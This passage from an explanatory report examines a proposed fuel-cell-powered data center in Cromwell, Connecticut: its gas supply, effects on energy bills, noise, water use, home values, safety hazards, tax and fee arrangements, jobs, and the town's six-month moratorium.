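Beacon could also be late. It still needs federal approval, according to WBUR's *Energy company proposes big natural gas pipeline expansion in New England* (2026), and it depends on more gas reaching Ramapo. Two expansions of another pipeline, Millennium, would help supply it, but one needs permission from New York State, which Marcellus Drilling News' *Millennium's Two New Expansions Set Up Enbridge's Project Beacon* (2026) calls "never a sure thing".

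The first phase might not need Beacon. Its computers would need only 5 to 7 million cubic feet of gas a day, and Emera or another trader might have enough existing pipeline capacity to deliver that. Finding 40 or 50 million cubic feet a day through the winter would be much harder.

### Would other people's bills go up?

Pennello quoted a resident who worried about electricity, among other things. People elsewhere in the country have had reason to worry about it too, because a utility may need new lines and substations when a data center joins the grid, and other customers can end up paying for part of them. Clean Energy Group's *States are stepping up to protect households from rising energy bills* (2026) describes expensive grid upgrades as a growing concern for households. Electricity costs are a sensitive subject in Connecticut, which has the third-highest electric rates in the country,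 according to Hartford Business Journal.

The campus would generate its own power. If that meant no 300-megawatt grid connection was built, neighbors would not have to pay for one.

The exception is the grid power that Global Common mentioned for offices and auxiliary loads. Offices use very little, but auxiliary loads usually include cooling, which would take 100 megawatts in the 400-megawatt example. That is several times as much as the known data centers in Connecticut use in total. A future owner might also ask the utility for backup power in case the fuel cells or the gas supply failed. The utility would then have to build capacity that might almost never be used. The company could settle both questions by stating the most grid power the site would ever draw.

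On-site power does much less to protect people from higher gas costs. New England heats many of its homes with gas and also uses it to generate about half its electricity. In winter both uses peak together, and Storrow (2026) noted in *Enbridge proposes expansion of New England pipeline* that the region has long worried that its pipelines are too small. Gas utilities generally hold firm contracts, so heating customers come first. Power plants often buy what is left, and when little is left, gas prices rise sharply and push up electricity prices.

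A data center on Geer Street would add to that competition if it opened before new pipeline capacity did. The gas it would burn in a day to power its computers could instead run ordinary gas plants producing about 250 to 300 megawatts. If the data center took that gas on a freezing evening, the grid would have to replace those plants' electricity, probably by burning oil. The effect on the winter power market would be much like that of connecting the data center to the grid.

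The campus would need less than 2% of the whole Algonquin system's capacity of about 3.1 billion cubic feet a day, according to figures in Argus Media's *Enbridge proposes Algonquin gas line expansion* (2023). On most days of the year, this would have no noticeable effect, but pipeline capacity is scarce when demand is highest. P&GJ's *Enbridge Approves AGT Enhancement Gas Transmission Pipeline in Northeast* reported that Enbridge is spending $300 million on a separate project to add 75 million cubic feet a day for gas utilities. Powering the computers in Cromwell could take more than half that added capacity.

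If the campus waited for Beacon and paid for its share, it would put much less pressure on prices, and its 20-year contract would help finance the expansion. Enbridge says Beacon could save the region up to $2 billion a year by reducing price spikes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Enbridge proposes expanding major New England gas pipeline to address energy costs* (2026). That estimate comes from the company selling the capacity, and the savings would be smaller if a large new user took a seventh of that capacity every day.

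Residents' concern about their bills is reasonable, although the likely cause is higher winter gas and electricity prices rather than the usual one, the cost of new power lines. Residents are unlikely to pay for new lines if the campus does stay off the grid. The effect on winter prices is probably small for an average household, but nobody has published an estimate for this project. It would be greatest if Global Common or a later owner opened the full campus before the new pipeline capacity was ready.

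## What did residents object to, and does the evidence bear them out?

Residents objected to the data center's likely noise, water use, air pollution and electricity demand. The evidence supports them best on noise, because more than 900 fuel cells could exceed Connecticut's night-time noise limit at nearby homes unless the builder muffled them or kept them well away from the homes. Depending on the cooling system, the campus could use almost no water or about three times as much as everyone in Cromwell uses at home. The fire risk depends on which batteries and backup fuels an operator would keep on site. There is little evidence that data centers lower house prices, although research on power plants gives homeowners some reason to worry.

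### How the opposition grew

Residents had already run one large campaign against development on Geer Street. When a company called Scannell proposed a very large warehouse there, they formed a private Facebook group of about 150 people and raised just over $17,000 for legal fees and technical help, according to The Day's *Cromwell says ‘no’ to a mega-warehouse*. The group advised members to study the town's zoning and wetlands rules and warned that "an emotional crusade" would not win. The town rejected the proposal. The warehouse may not have been planned for the same land as the data center, but the dispute showed people in the area how to fight a big project.

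Global Common had been advertising the data center since at least early April 2026. NBC Connecticut reported that in November the Board of Education discussed the data center's possible effects and parents' concerns. The board has no power over zoning.

Moritz and Lockhart (2026) reported on December 2, in *Cromwell to vote on moratorium to block data center developer*, that a vote on a six-month pause could come that week. The Planning and Zoning Commission held its hearing the next day, and Moritz reported that hundreds of residents came to protest. That is a large turnout for a town of 14,363 people (Connecticut Conference of Municipalities, *Town of Cromwell*), since even 200 people would be about one resident in 70.

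"All of it concerns me," one resident said in Pennello's report, listing noise, air, water and electricity. At least one speaker at the hearing supported the project, and a photograph shows another resident, Nicole Guillet, reacting as that person spoke.

Disputes over data centers are similar across the country. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research group in New York State, lists water and energy demand, noise, strain on the grid and higher utility bills among critics' concerns. Supporters cite economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base.

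Cromwell residents had less to examine than people at some other hearings because Global Common had not filed an application as of late September. The commission had no formal noise study, water plan or emergency plan to review. The company's promises about gravel trucks and open space would not limit a future operator's noise, water use or fuel storage. In Vineland, New Jersey, by contrast, representatives of a 300-megawatt data center spent much of a six-hour hearing defending a specific plan for fuel cells and stored gas, WHYY reported.

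### Would neighbors hear it?

Engineers measure sound in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times as much sound energy, which people generally hear as about twice as loud. Conversation is around 60 decibels and a quiet library is around 40. Two identical machines running together are 3 decibels louder than one, and a thousand are 30 decibels louder.

Most noise laws use dBA, a version of the decibel scale that gives the most weight to the middle of the range of human hearing. The data center rules in Howell Township, Michigan, also define dBC, which gives more weight to low-frequency sound. The township says this sound travels and penetrates farther than treble.

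The choice of scale matters for the steady hum that fans, transformers and other equipment can produce. A 70-decibel hum at 63 hertz, a deep bass note, measures about 69 dBC but only 44 dBA. People would hear it clearly outdoors, yet it could comply with a limit of 51 dBA.

Connecticut's limits for noise reaching a residential property depend on the time of day and the kind of land use that produces the noise:

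| Source of the noise | Day, 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 61 dBA | 51 dBA |
| Commercial | 55 dBA | 45 dBA |

Each limit is 5 decibels lower if the noise contains an audible tone, which gives neighbors some protection against a hum. The fuel cells would probably count as industrial, but a data center also resembles some commercial uses, so the developer and the town might disagree about which limits apply.

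Bloom Energy, the likely type of supplier, has rated its fuel cells at less than 70 dBA from six feet away. A rough estimate for the campus adds up the noise of all the units as if they stood at one point, then subtracts 6 decibels for each doubling of distance:

| Distance from the center of the fuel cells | First phase, 40 MW (about 123 units) | Full campus, 300 MW (about 923 units) |
|---|---|---|
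| 1,000 feet | 46 dBA | 55 dBA |
| 2,000 feet | 40 dBA | 49 dBA |
| 3,000 feet | 37 dBA | 46 dBA |

By this estimate, noise from the full campus would exceed the industrial night limit of 51 dBA at any home within about 1,600 feet, and the stricter commercial limit of 45 dBA within about 3,200 feet. A square 159-acre site would be only about 2,600 feet across, and Global Common's illustration put the fuel cells in a corner.

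Actual levels could be lower, because the manufacturer's figure is an upper limit and the units would partly block each other's sound. A well-designed wall could remove about 10 decibels, although walls work less well against low frequencies. The estimate is hard to check because there is little experience with fuel cell plants on this scale. WHYY reported that the 300-megawatt plan in Vineland would be Bloom's largest at a single site.

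The estimate also leaves out cooling, which can be the main source of noise at a data center. If the cooling equipment were as loud as the fuel cells, it would raise the total by 3 decibels. An operator can buy slower, quieter fans, but they usually cost more and take up more space.

Data center noise has been a real problem elsewhere, and companies can reduce it. In Chandler, Arizona, residents complained for years about a hum from a data center owned by CyrusOne, which also operates in Connecticut. The company agreed to spend about $2 million to muffle its chillers, as Bianca Bosker reported in *Why Everything Is Getting Louder* (The Atlantic, 2019). It is better to include such equipment in the original design than to add it after neighbors have lost sleep.

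Virginia has far more experience with data centers than any other state. Its Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which studies policy for the legislature, concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that data centers are largely incompatible with residential areas because of their industrial scale. About a third of the state's data centers were nonetheless near such areas. The commission's conclusion supports residents who thought Geer Street was a poor location.

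A data center could meet the legal limit and still disturb residents' sleep. The World Health Organization's European office recommended in 2009 that average night noise outside homes stay below 40 decibels to protect sleep and health. That is 11 decibels below Connecticut's industrial limit. The difference matters more for a data center, which makes noise all night, than for a factory that closes in the evening. Traffic on Interstate 91 and Route 9 might mask some of the noise, depending on where people live, but traffic usually thins out after midnight.

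For schools, daytime noise matters more. A widely used American standard recommends no more than 35 dBA of background noise in an empty classroom. Closed windows typically reduce outside noise by 20 to 25 decibels, so a classroom 1,000 feet from the full set of fuel cells would probably meet the standard. With the windows open, the reduction might be only 10 to 15 decibels, which would not be enough.

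If the site had backup generators, they would be louder than the fuel cells. Connecticut exempts emergency-related noise from its limits, including noise from emergency generators. An operator could schedule routine generator tests for weekday afternoons to avoid disturbing people's sleep, or for after school to avoid disrupting lessons.

Before approving such a project, the town could ask for a study of noise from the finished campus with every fan and fuel cell running on a hot night. It could also require measurements in dBC and a binding noise limit at the nearest homes. A study of the first phase alone would miss most of the noise, since the full campus would be about 9 decibels louder.

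### Would it drain the town's water supply?

Data centers use water mainly to get rid of heat. The amount depends on which of several methods the operator chooses:

- **Evaporative cooling** works like sweat. Warm water runs through a tower, part of it evaporates, and the rest returns cooler. Evaporation takes about 390 gallons for each megawatt-hour of heat. The operator also drains some water to stop minerals from building up, which brings the total to about 500 gallons.
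- **Dry cooling** circulates the same liquid through pipes while fans blow outside air over them, as in a car radiator. It uses almost no water once the pipes are full.
- **Mixed systems** rely on air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. Their use varies widely with the climate and the temperature that the computers can tolerate.

The average for existing data centers is a useful middle case. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which produced the federal estimate that they used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, estimated their direct water use that year at about 66 billion liters, or about 100 gallons per megawatt-hour.

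| Cooling | Gallons per MWh | First phase, 40 MW | Full campus, 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative all year | About 500 | 480,000 gallons a day | 3.6 million gallons a day |
| National average | About 100 | 96,000 gallons a day | 720,000 gallons a day |
| Dry | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

Americans each use about 82 gallons of water a day at home, according to the US Geological Survey. At that rate, Cromwell's residents use about 1.2 million gallons a day. The full campus would need three times that amount if it used evaporative cooling year-round, or about 60% of that amount if it used water at the national average rate for data centers.

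Virginia's legislative review commission found that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. That is good reason to doubt that every data center depletes its town's water supply. But most existing data centers are much smaller than 300 megawatts, so a typical one's water use is weak evidence of how much this project would use.

Global Common's April listing did not name a cooling system, and an eventual operator would probably choose one. But LoopNet's copy of the listing attributed low operating costs partly to "heat recovery systems", which could mean chillers driven by the fuel cells' exhaust. A basic chiller of this kind releases about twice as much heat outdoors as an electric chiller for the same amount of cooling. If the operator removed that heat by evaporation, the water demand for that part of the cooling could roughly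 double.

Water use also depends on the type of fuel cell. Bloom's cells need almost no outside water in normal operation because they reuse the steam that forms inside them. FuelCell Energy, which uses a different technology, has rated its 2.8-megawatt plant at an average of about 9 gallons of water a minute. Enough of those plants to produce 300 megawatts would take in about 1.4 million gallons a day, more than the town's residents use at home, and discharge about half of it as wastewater. The campus could therefore use a lot of water even if its cooling used none.

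A data center with moderate average daily water use can still cause problems in summer. Evaporative cooling systems use the most water on hot days, when people also water their lawns and public supplies are most strained. The town would need to know the highest daily demand as well as the yearly total.

The operator would also need a source of water. Connecticut generally requires a state permit to take more than 50,000 gallons a day from a well, stream or river, so a large private supply would face a separate review. Another possible source is treated wastewater from the Mattabassett District's regional sewage plant in Cromwell. Data centers in Northern Virginia use it for cooling. This would spare drinking water, but someone would have to pay for pipes and extra treatment.

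Requiring dry cooling is the most direct way to protect the water supply, but it could make the noise problem worse because dry systems need more fans. They also use more electricity in hot weather. The commission would need to review water use and noise together, because a developer could otherwise promise low water use one month and low noise the next without showing that a single design could achieve both.

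### Would nearby homes lose value?

Owners live in about three quarters of Cromwell's occupied homes, and the median home was worth $311,300 in 2023, according to the Connecticut Conference of Municipalities. A 5% drop in value would cost the owner of such a home more than $15,000, which would matter more to many families than any change in their electric bill.

Researchers at George Mason University analyzed 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and found no sign that being close to one lowered prices. Homes nearer to data centers tended to sell for more.

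That does not mean data centers raise the value of nearby homes. Developers in Northern Virginia have built them near major roads, fiber-optic lines and growing job centers, all of which can raise home prices. A study of sales in a single year cannot easily separate their effect from that of the data centers. Buyers in Northern Virginia may also be more used to data centers than buyers in a small Connecticut town.

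A more convincing study would follow prices before and after a data center was announced and compare them with prices in similar neighborhoods without one. In *The Effect of Power Plants on Local Housing Values and Rents* (2011), economist Lucas Davis made a before-and-after comparison for power plants, using 1990 and 2000 census data on neighborhoods near plants that opened between those years. Housing values and rents within two miles of a plant fell by 3% to 7% relative to other areas, with some evidence of larger losses closer to the plant.

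For a home worth $311,300, that range would be about $9,300 to $21,800. The comparison makes sense because the Cromwell campus would include a power plant, but it probably overstates the effect because Davis studied plants that burn fuel. Fuel cells have no tall smokestacks and emit very little of the pollution that causes smog. A campus without a large grid connection also might not need new high-voltage lines.

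The loss would also depend on what buyers could see and hear. Homes behind a hill or a hundred acres of woods might lose nothing, while a constant hum could make a house across the street harder to sell. If the project replaced the gravel trucks with a quiet, well-screened campus, a few homes might gain value. The worry about prices is reasonable for the closest homes, but there is no good evidence of a large town-wide loss.

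Uncertainty about a 300-megawatt project can affect home sales before construction begins, because buyers who hear about it may offer less or look elsewhere. Nobody has published an analysis of Cromwell home sales since the project became public, and a town with fewer than 6,000 households would have very few sales in a few months.

### How dangerous would the equipment be?

People in this part of Connecticut have a particular reason to take gas safety seriously. On February 7, 2010, an explosion killed six workers and injured dozens more at the Kleen Energy power plant, which was under construction in Middletown, the next town south. Workers were using high-pressure natural gas to blow debris out of new pipes, and the escaping gas ignited. The federal Chemical Safety Board urged the industry to stop the practice, and Connecticut banned it for power plants the following year.

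The ban makes a repeat of that accident much less likely on Geer Street. Fuel cells also hold little gas at any moment and receive it at much lower pressure than that in a long-distance pipeline. Leaks and fires remain possible, so engineers use gas detectors, automatic shutoff valves and minimum distances between equipment and buildings.

Much of the gas hazard already exists, because three large pipelines cross the site. A federal formula estimates the area where a pipeline rupture and fire could cause serious harm. For example, the formula gives a radius of about 570 feet for a 30-inch pipe at 750 pounds per square inch. Building the campus would not enlarge that area, but it would put more workers inside it. Digging near the lines during construction would also add some risk, since excavation is a common cause of pipeline damage.

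Backup fuel could add a larger hazard. The Vineland developer proposed storing liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled into a compact liquid, on the site. A spill can quickly form a cloud of flammable vapor, so storage tanks need wide safety zones. Global Common instead advertised a "redundant" supply from its three pipelines, but an operator might still ask later to store gas or diesel in case a pipeline failed.

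The quantity of diesel could be large. A big generator uses about 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so supplying 300 megawatts for one day would take about 500,000 gallons. Diesel is much harder to ignite than gasoline, and a leak into soil or groundwater is more likely than a fire. Double-walled tanks and containment basins greatly reduce the risk of a leak.

Batteries are harder to avoid because data centers use them to keep computers running in the seconds or minutes before backup power starts. Many operators now choose lithium-ion batteries. If one overheats, it can release toxic gas and make nearby batteries overheat too, and the fire may reignite after it seems to be out. A lithium-ion battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in September 2025 took about 22 hours to put out and disrupted hundreds of public services.

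Five minutes of backup for 300 megawatts would require 25 megawatt-hours of batteries, about 2% of the capacity of the battery plant at Moss Landing, California, where a fire in January 2025 forced more than a thousand people to leave their homes. A campus that makes its own power might need more, because fuel cells adjust slowly when computers suddenly draw more or less electricity. Placing the batteries in many small, separate enclosures would make a large fire less likely.

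Chemical leaks are a related worry. Anne Thurlow, chair of East Lyme's Zoning Commission, said in August that people across the country were still working out the effects of "chemical runoffs", among other things, Moritz and Lockhart reported. Cooling systems often contain additives that prevent corrosion or bacterial growth. The filters that remove sulfur from a fuel cell's gas can also trap benzene, which causes cancer, and the Environmental Protection Agency has treated used filters as hazardous waste. These materials should leave the site in sealed containers or go to a treatment plant. Harm to neighbors would require a leak or careless handling, and there is little reason to expect contaminated runoff from normal operation.

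Parents need to know how far the batteries and fuel tanks would be from each school, which way smoke would usually blow, and whether firefighters could get close enough to fight a fire. A detailed site plan and an emergency plan could provide this information. Until a developer files them, there is no sound basis for calling the campus dangerous or safe for schools.

### Did the plan advance before the public knew?

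The order of events gives residents a reason for distrust. Global Common told investors in April that it had secured municipal support, about seven months before the school board discussed parents' concerns. Another copy of the advertisement, on LoopNet, also listed "Strong local government backing" among the site's features. A resident who saw either version could reasonably conclude that town officials had made up their minds.

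The available facts do not show that they had. The company's only specific evidence was the town's zoning letter, and town staff write such letters for many property owners.

Anyone could read the advertisement, so the plan was not strictly secret, but few people check commercial property listings to find out what might happen on their street. Developers commonly talk to town staff before they file anything, and towns generally do not have to notify neighbors about those conversations. This lets a developer drop an unworkable idea before spending much money on it, but it also means that a company can work for months to secure land and gas before neighbors have heard of the project.

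The town could clear up much of this by publishing the zoning letter and any other correspondence with Global Common. Residents can also request those records under Connecticut's Freedom of Information Act, although the town may withhold some material, such as trade secrets. The records would show whether anyone offered the company support or only explained the zoning rules.

Residents had good reason to speak up before an application arrived. Connecticut law does not generally require a public hearing on a site plan for a use that zoning allows by right. If Global Common's reading of the rules was correct, neighbors might have had no formal chance to testify before the commission approved the project.

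## What would the town have earned in taxes and jobs?

Cromwell's income from the data center would have depended mainly on the fee it negotiated in place of property tax, and no proposed fee is publicly known. Waterford agreed in 2023 to a deal averaging $7.7 million a year. Without an exemption, the first phase on Geer Street alone might have owed Cromwell about $19 million a year. That phase would probably have employed a few dozen permanent workers, and the full campus perhaps two or three hundred.

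### What the 2021 law offers

Public Act 21-1 exempts large data centers from sales tax and local property tax for 20 or 30 years. The Connecticut General Assembly's *CHAPTER 588n* sets these minimum investments:

| Length of exemption | In an enterprise or opportunity zone | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $50 million | $200 million |
| 30 years | $200 million | $400 million |

The zones are areas, usually poorer ones, where governments offer tax breaks to attract investment. Whether Geer Street is in one probably makes no difference, because even the 40-megawatt first phase would likely cost more than $400 million. Tenants' spending on their own computers counts toward the total.

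The sales tax exemption covers equipment, some services and electricity. The property tax exemption covers land, buildings, computers and equipment that ensures "an uninterrupted power supply". That phrase clearly fits backup generators, but it may not fit fuel cells that supply all of a site's power. If Cromwell could tax the full campus's fuel cells, the tax would be roughly $25 million to $33 million a year when they were new. But the fuel cells might still be exempt, because Connecticut has a separate property tax exemption for some Class I energy equipment, and Global Common describes its fuel cells as Class I.

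The legislature passed the law in about a week, without a public hearing. Connecticut Public's *Will Connecticut’s Race To Attract Data Centers Pay Off* attributes the rush to a tax on electronic financial trades that New Jersey was considering. Connecticut hoped to lure away the stock exchanges' computers, but New Jersey's bill stalled and the exchanges stayed. The House passed the Connecticut law 133 to 13 and the Senate 29 to 5, according to MetroHartford Alliance's *Gov. Lamont signs bill providing long-term tax breaks for data centers*.

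Lawmakers tried to end the incentives in 2026, but the session closed in May without a final vote. The Energy and Technology Committee had approved a repeal bill, S.B. 245, on March 17 and sent it to the finance committee, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Eliminating Certain Tax Incentives for Data Centers* (2026). *Here are some CT bills that didn't pass in 2026* (Moritz and Peck-Suzuki, 2026) reported that interest in repeal had faded because the state's expensive electricity was already deterring developers. By then Global Common had been advertising a campus with its own power for at least a month.

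The 2021 law therefore remained in force unamended after the session. The next regular session runs from January to June 2027, so lawmakers could change the law's terms while Cromwell's moratorium is still in effect.

### How much bargaining power a town has

The law requires the owner of a qualifying data center to sign a host municipality fee agreement before construction starts, but it sets no minimum fee or formula. Randy Collins of the Connecticut Conference of Municipalities, which represents towns, stressed that towns can refuse a deal they don't like, according to Government Technology's *Connecticut Tax Break Bill Aims to Entice Data Centers*.

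A fee agreement with the town is worth more to a developer than the property tax alone. Connecticut Public reported that developers can apply for the state incentives only after they have agreed on a fee with the town. The sales tax exemption would save $63.5 million on the first $1 billion of computers at the state's 6.35% rate, and more each time the owner replaced them.

It is less clear whether a developer could give up the exemptions and build without an agreement. The law defines a "qualified data center" so broadly that almost any building full of networked servers fits, whether or not its owner wants a tax break. Groton's town manager, John Burt, said the agreements "are required before anything could be built", according to The Day's *Data center agreement proposed for land south of I-95 in Groton* (2022). If he is correct, Cromwell could block a data center by refusing to sign,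 even where zoning allows one by right. But the same part of the law requires each agreement to provide for recovering exempted taxes, which suggests this part was written for owners who take the exemption. An owner who declined the exemption might need no agreement and would owe the full tax.

Global Common gave no tax, fee or job figures in its September description, and no draft agreement with Cromwell is publicly known. The company and town officials may have discussed figures privately.

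### What Waterford agreed to

NE Edge offered Waterford $231 million over 30 years for its two-building project at the Millstone plant. First Selectman Rob Brule, the town's chief elected official, signed an agreement in March 2023, according to The Day's *Union workers, Waterford residents debate plan for data center* (2023). The draft in NE Edge's *Proposed Host Data Centers Project* (2023) breaks the money down:

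| | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1,132,000 sq ft | 428,000 sq ft |
| Yearly fee | $3.5 million | $1.31 million |
| Payment 30 days after the building permit | $10 million | $3.75 million |
| Extra payment every five years, five times | $6 million | $2.25 million |
| Total over 30 years, before increases | $145 million | $54.4 million |

These amounts add up to about $199 million. Yearly increases presumably make up the rest. If the increases applied only to the yearly fee, they would average about 1.3%, below the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target, so the payments would probably lose buying power over time.

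Under the draft, NE Edge would also measure background sound near the closest homes for a week, then design the buildings to meet a noise standard acceptable to the town. A similar clause could be valuable in Cromwell, because a fee agreement can include conditions that the zoning commission has little power to impose on a by-right project.

The draft did not guarantee Waterford any of its large total. It tied the first payment to a building permit and the yearly fees to a finished building, and the project stalled in January 2024. The draft gave NE Edge three years to apply for its first permit. If the signed version kept this term, the deadline passed in March 2026 unless an appeal extended it.

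Other towns received much smaller offers. In Groton, NE Edge proposed paying $500,000 a year per building, CT Examiner reported. NE Edge's chief executive, Tom Quinn, expected the total to be about $1.5 million a year, according to The Day's *Data center developer requests Groton Town Council make a decision soon*. In the small town of Bozrah, the first selectman said the town badly needed $3.5 million from a proposed data center, according to CT Examiner's *Facing Budget Squeeze, Bozrah to Decide on Approving a ‘Hyperscale’ Data Center* (2022).

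### What full taxation would bring in

Suppose the first phase had $400 million of buildings, including their cooling and electrical systems, and $1 billion of computers. These are round numbers for illustration, based on $10 million per megawatt for the buildings and $25 million per megawatt for the computers. They leave out the land and the fuel cells.

Connecticut towns tax property on 70% of its market value. They state the tax rate in mills, and one mill is $1 of tax per $1,000 of assessed value, as the State of Connecticut's *Mill Rates* explains. The Connecticut Conference of Municipalities lists Cromwell's rate as 27.33 mills for fiscal 2025, and the rate for 2026–27 may differ. The yearly tax on the buildings would be:

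- $400 million × 70% = $280 million of assessed value
- $280 million × 27.33 ÷ 1,000 = $7.65 million.

Computers lose taxable value much faster than buildings. Many Connecticut assessors use a schedule that values them at 95% of purchase price in the first year, but only 20% from the fifth year on. State law also allows towns to adopt a steeper schedule.

| Age of computers | Share of price counted | Tax on computers | Tax on buildings | Total |
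|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95% | $18.2 million | $7.7 million | $25.8 million |
| Year 2 | 80% | $15.3 million | $7.7 million | $23.0 million |
| Year 3 | 60% | $11.5 million | $7.7 million | $19.1 million |
| Year 4 | 40% | $7.7 million | $7.7 million | $15.3 million |
| Year 5 | 20% | $3.8 million | $7.7 million | $11.5 million |
| Five-year average | 59% | $11.3 million | $7.7 million | $18.9 million |

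If the owner replaced the computers every five years at the same price, the average tax would stay at about $18.9 million. Regular replacement is realistic, as state officials thought one planned Connecticut data center might spend $100 million or more on equipment every four years, according to Hartford Business Journal. An owner who kept using old computers would pay closer to $11.5 million. A fixed fee would protect the town from these changes in revenue.

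Waterford's average of $7.7 million a year is about 41% of the tax the first phase would owe in this example. It happens to match the tax on the buildings alone, so a fee of that size would raise as much as taxing the buildings and exempting the computers.

The comparison overstates what the town would give up, because a large new taxpayer usually leads a town to lower its tax rate. Cromwell's taxable property was worth $1.91 billion in 2025, and the first phase would add an average of about $690 million. If the town kept its budget the same, the rate would fall to about 20 mills and the first phase would pay about $14 million a year. The full campus would be 7.5 times as large and would owe $142 million a year at the current rate, three times what Cromwell charged on all real estate and business equipment in fiscal 2025. No town would keep its rate that high with so much new property to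 tax.

If Cromwell used a $7.7 million fee entirely to cut taxes, the owner of a median home, worth $311,300, would save about $880 a year. Taxing the first phase in full would save that owner about $1,580. If a median home beside the site lost 5% of its value, saving $880 a year would take nearly 18 years to make up the loss.

Two details in the law could cost Cromwell money:

- The exemption extends to buildings and computers that the owner adds later on the same site. If the town accepted a flat fee for 40 megawatts, it might receive nothing more when the campus grew to 300. A fee per megawatt would avoid this.
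- Cromwell's Fire District sets its own tax, which was 3 mills in 2024, according to the Town of Cromwell (2024). The law requires a fee agreement with the municipality and does not mention fire districts. The town would need to secure a share for the district, which would have to respond to any fire at the campus.

If a data center breaks the agreement, the law gives its owner 180 days to fix the problem. If the owner doesn't, the agreement ends, and the town can collect property tax from the date of the violation, backed by a claim on the property. The state exemption passes to later owners, so Global Common could sell the project with the exemption still in place.

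### How many jobs?

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. Connecticut Public reported that David Lehman, the state's economic development commissioner in 2021, estimated 25 to 50 permanent jobs per project. The outlet put construction jobs at well over 1,000 per site. Virginia's legislative review commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, and that about 1,500 people work on site at the height of construction.

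MetroHartford Alliance, a regional business group, estimated in 2019 that building a 32-megawatt data center, slightly smaller than Cromwell's first phase, could support 2,065 jobs, including 140 permanent ones with average pay above $100,000. This figure is much higher than Lehman's, which may be because studies of this kind usually count jobs at suppliers and at shops where workers spend their wages.

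If a 32-megawatt data center employs 25 to 50 workers and staffing grows in proportion to power, a 300-megawatt campus would employ about 230 to 470. The lower end is more likely, because buildings on one campus can share security guards and technicians.

Construction totals can also seem larger than they are. The Commercial Record (2023) reported that a building trades council predicted 1 million hours of union labor in Waterford. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 500 years of full-time work, or 250 full-time jobs lasting two years. More than 250 people would work on the site, but many for only a few weeks or months.

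Cromwell residents would not necessarily get these jobs, and the town would collect no income tax from the workers because Connecticut's income tax goes to the state.

### Would hosting one have been worth it?

Supporters argue that a discounted payment is better than an empty lot. Collins told Connecticut Public that a town with no other prospects for a parcel might reasonably accept $1 million, even if full taxation would bring $5 million. State Senator Heather Somers of Groton called data centers "low impact" because their few employees cause little traffic. They also add few children to local schools, which account for much of a town's budget. Somers's argument is weaker for the Geer Street campus, which would include more than 900 fuel cells.

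The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) summarizes testimony from business groups and some local officials who defended the tax breaks when the legislature considered ending them. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association said repeal would discourage investment in projects that take years to plan. Naugatuck's mayor, Pete Hess, wanted to keep the incentives only for data centers that normally run without grid power and use no public water. The Cromwell project might meet the first condition, depending on its auxiliary loads, but its water source is unknown.

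Opponents say the public gives up too much for too few jobs. State Senator Matt Lesser of Middletown, whose district included Cromwell, was one of five senators who voted against the 2021 law. He warned in the debate that the industry would "provide few lasting jobs" while taxpayers paid for 30-year tax breaks. The worked example gives that view some support. With a fee like Waterford's, Cromwell would receive about $11 million a year less from the first phase than it would from full tax at the current rate. If the first phase employed 50 people, the discount would be more than $220,000 a year per job, not counting the state's lost sales tax.

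Lehman answered that without incentives the investment would not come, so there would be no tax to lose. That is a fair point about a business that can choose among more than 30 states with similar breaks. But Lehman expected the number of approved projects to reach the "mid- to high-single digits" within three years. Moritz and Peck-Suzuki reported that only one company had qualified by May 2026.

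Few other sites can match Geer Street's gas pipelines, so Cromwell has a reason to ask for much more than Groton's $500,000 per building. It could also ask for a large payment due when the building permit is issued, as Waterford did, because a project without a tenant may never get far enough to owe yearly fees.

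## What does the six-month moratorium stop, and what does it leave untouched?

The moratorium stops Global Common from getting zoning approval for a data center in Cromwell until about early June 2027. It does not stop the company from asking the state to approve its fuel cells, and it does not settle what the town's rules will be afterward. It helps the town mostly by giving it time to write new rules. Under Connecticut law, a zoning application is subject to the rules in force on the day the developer files it, and Global Common had not filed one as of late September. Any new rules the commission wants to apply to Geer Street need to take effect before the pause ends.

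### What the town adopted

The Planning and Zoning Commission almost certainly adopted the moratorium, because a zoning moratorium in Connecticut is an amendment to the zoning regulations and the commission held the December 3 hearing. News summaries such as Moritz's give the length of the pause but not the vote, the definition of a data center, any exemptions or the exact dates. The amendment would include most of these details, and state law requires the town clerk to have a copy.

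A zoning change takes effect on a date the commission chooses, but only after the town has filed that copy and published a notice of the decision. If that date falls after the vote, a site plan filed in between would still come under the old rules. There is no sign that Global Common filed one then, and Pennello described its plans as stalled.

Measures in other towns differ in what they cover. The draft Mullen wrote for Morris would halt both the "acceptance and approval" of applications, so it would also block those already filed but not yet approved, though state law might protect those developers. Groton's commission exempted data centers smaller than 5,000 square feet, according to CT Examiner. A similar exemption in Cromwell would cover a company's server room but not a 300-megawatt campus.

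New Haven considered a broader measure. It would stop all city departments from accepting or approving applications and would cover conversions of existing buildings, Hartford Business Journal reported. A zoning amendment doesn't bind every department, but it has much the same effect on new construction because, under state law, a building official cannot issue a building permit until the zoning officer certifies that the project complies with zoning.

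Moratoriums usually expire automatically. The Town of Plymouth's pause on large ground-mounted solar projects, for example, runs from November 15, 2025, to November 15, 2026. To extend Cromwell's moratorium, the commission would have to amend the regulations again, with another public notice, hearing and vote.

### How much the commission can do in six months

The commission could use the pause to define data centers by size or power use, require a special permit for large ones, set noise limits and minimum distances from homes, or remove data centers from the list of permitted uses. The planning office would probably do much of the drafting, since the Town of Cromwell's *Planning & Development* lists technical help with updating the zoning regulations among staff duties.

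Six months is a tight schedule for adopting zoning rules on data centers. State law requires the town to publish its first notice 10 to 15 days before a hearing on a zoning change and to put the proposed text on file at least 10 days before. If the change affects land within 500 feet of another town, as town-wide rules probably would, the commission must also notify the regional council of governments 30 days ahead.

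If the commission finished its hearing in one evening in mid-May, it could spend about four months on a draft. If the hearing stretched over three months, as Wallingford's did, it would have to open in early March, with the draft ready by early February. The commission would then have two months to hire any noise or water experts, get their advice and write the rules.

### Why the commission could not simply refuse the project

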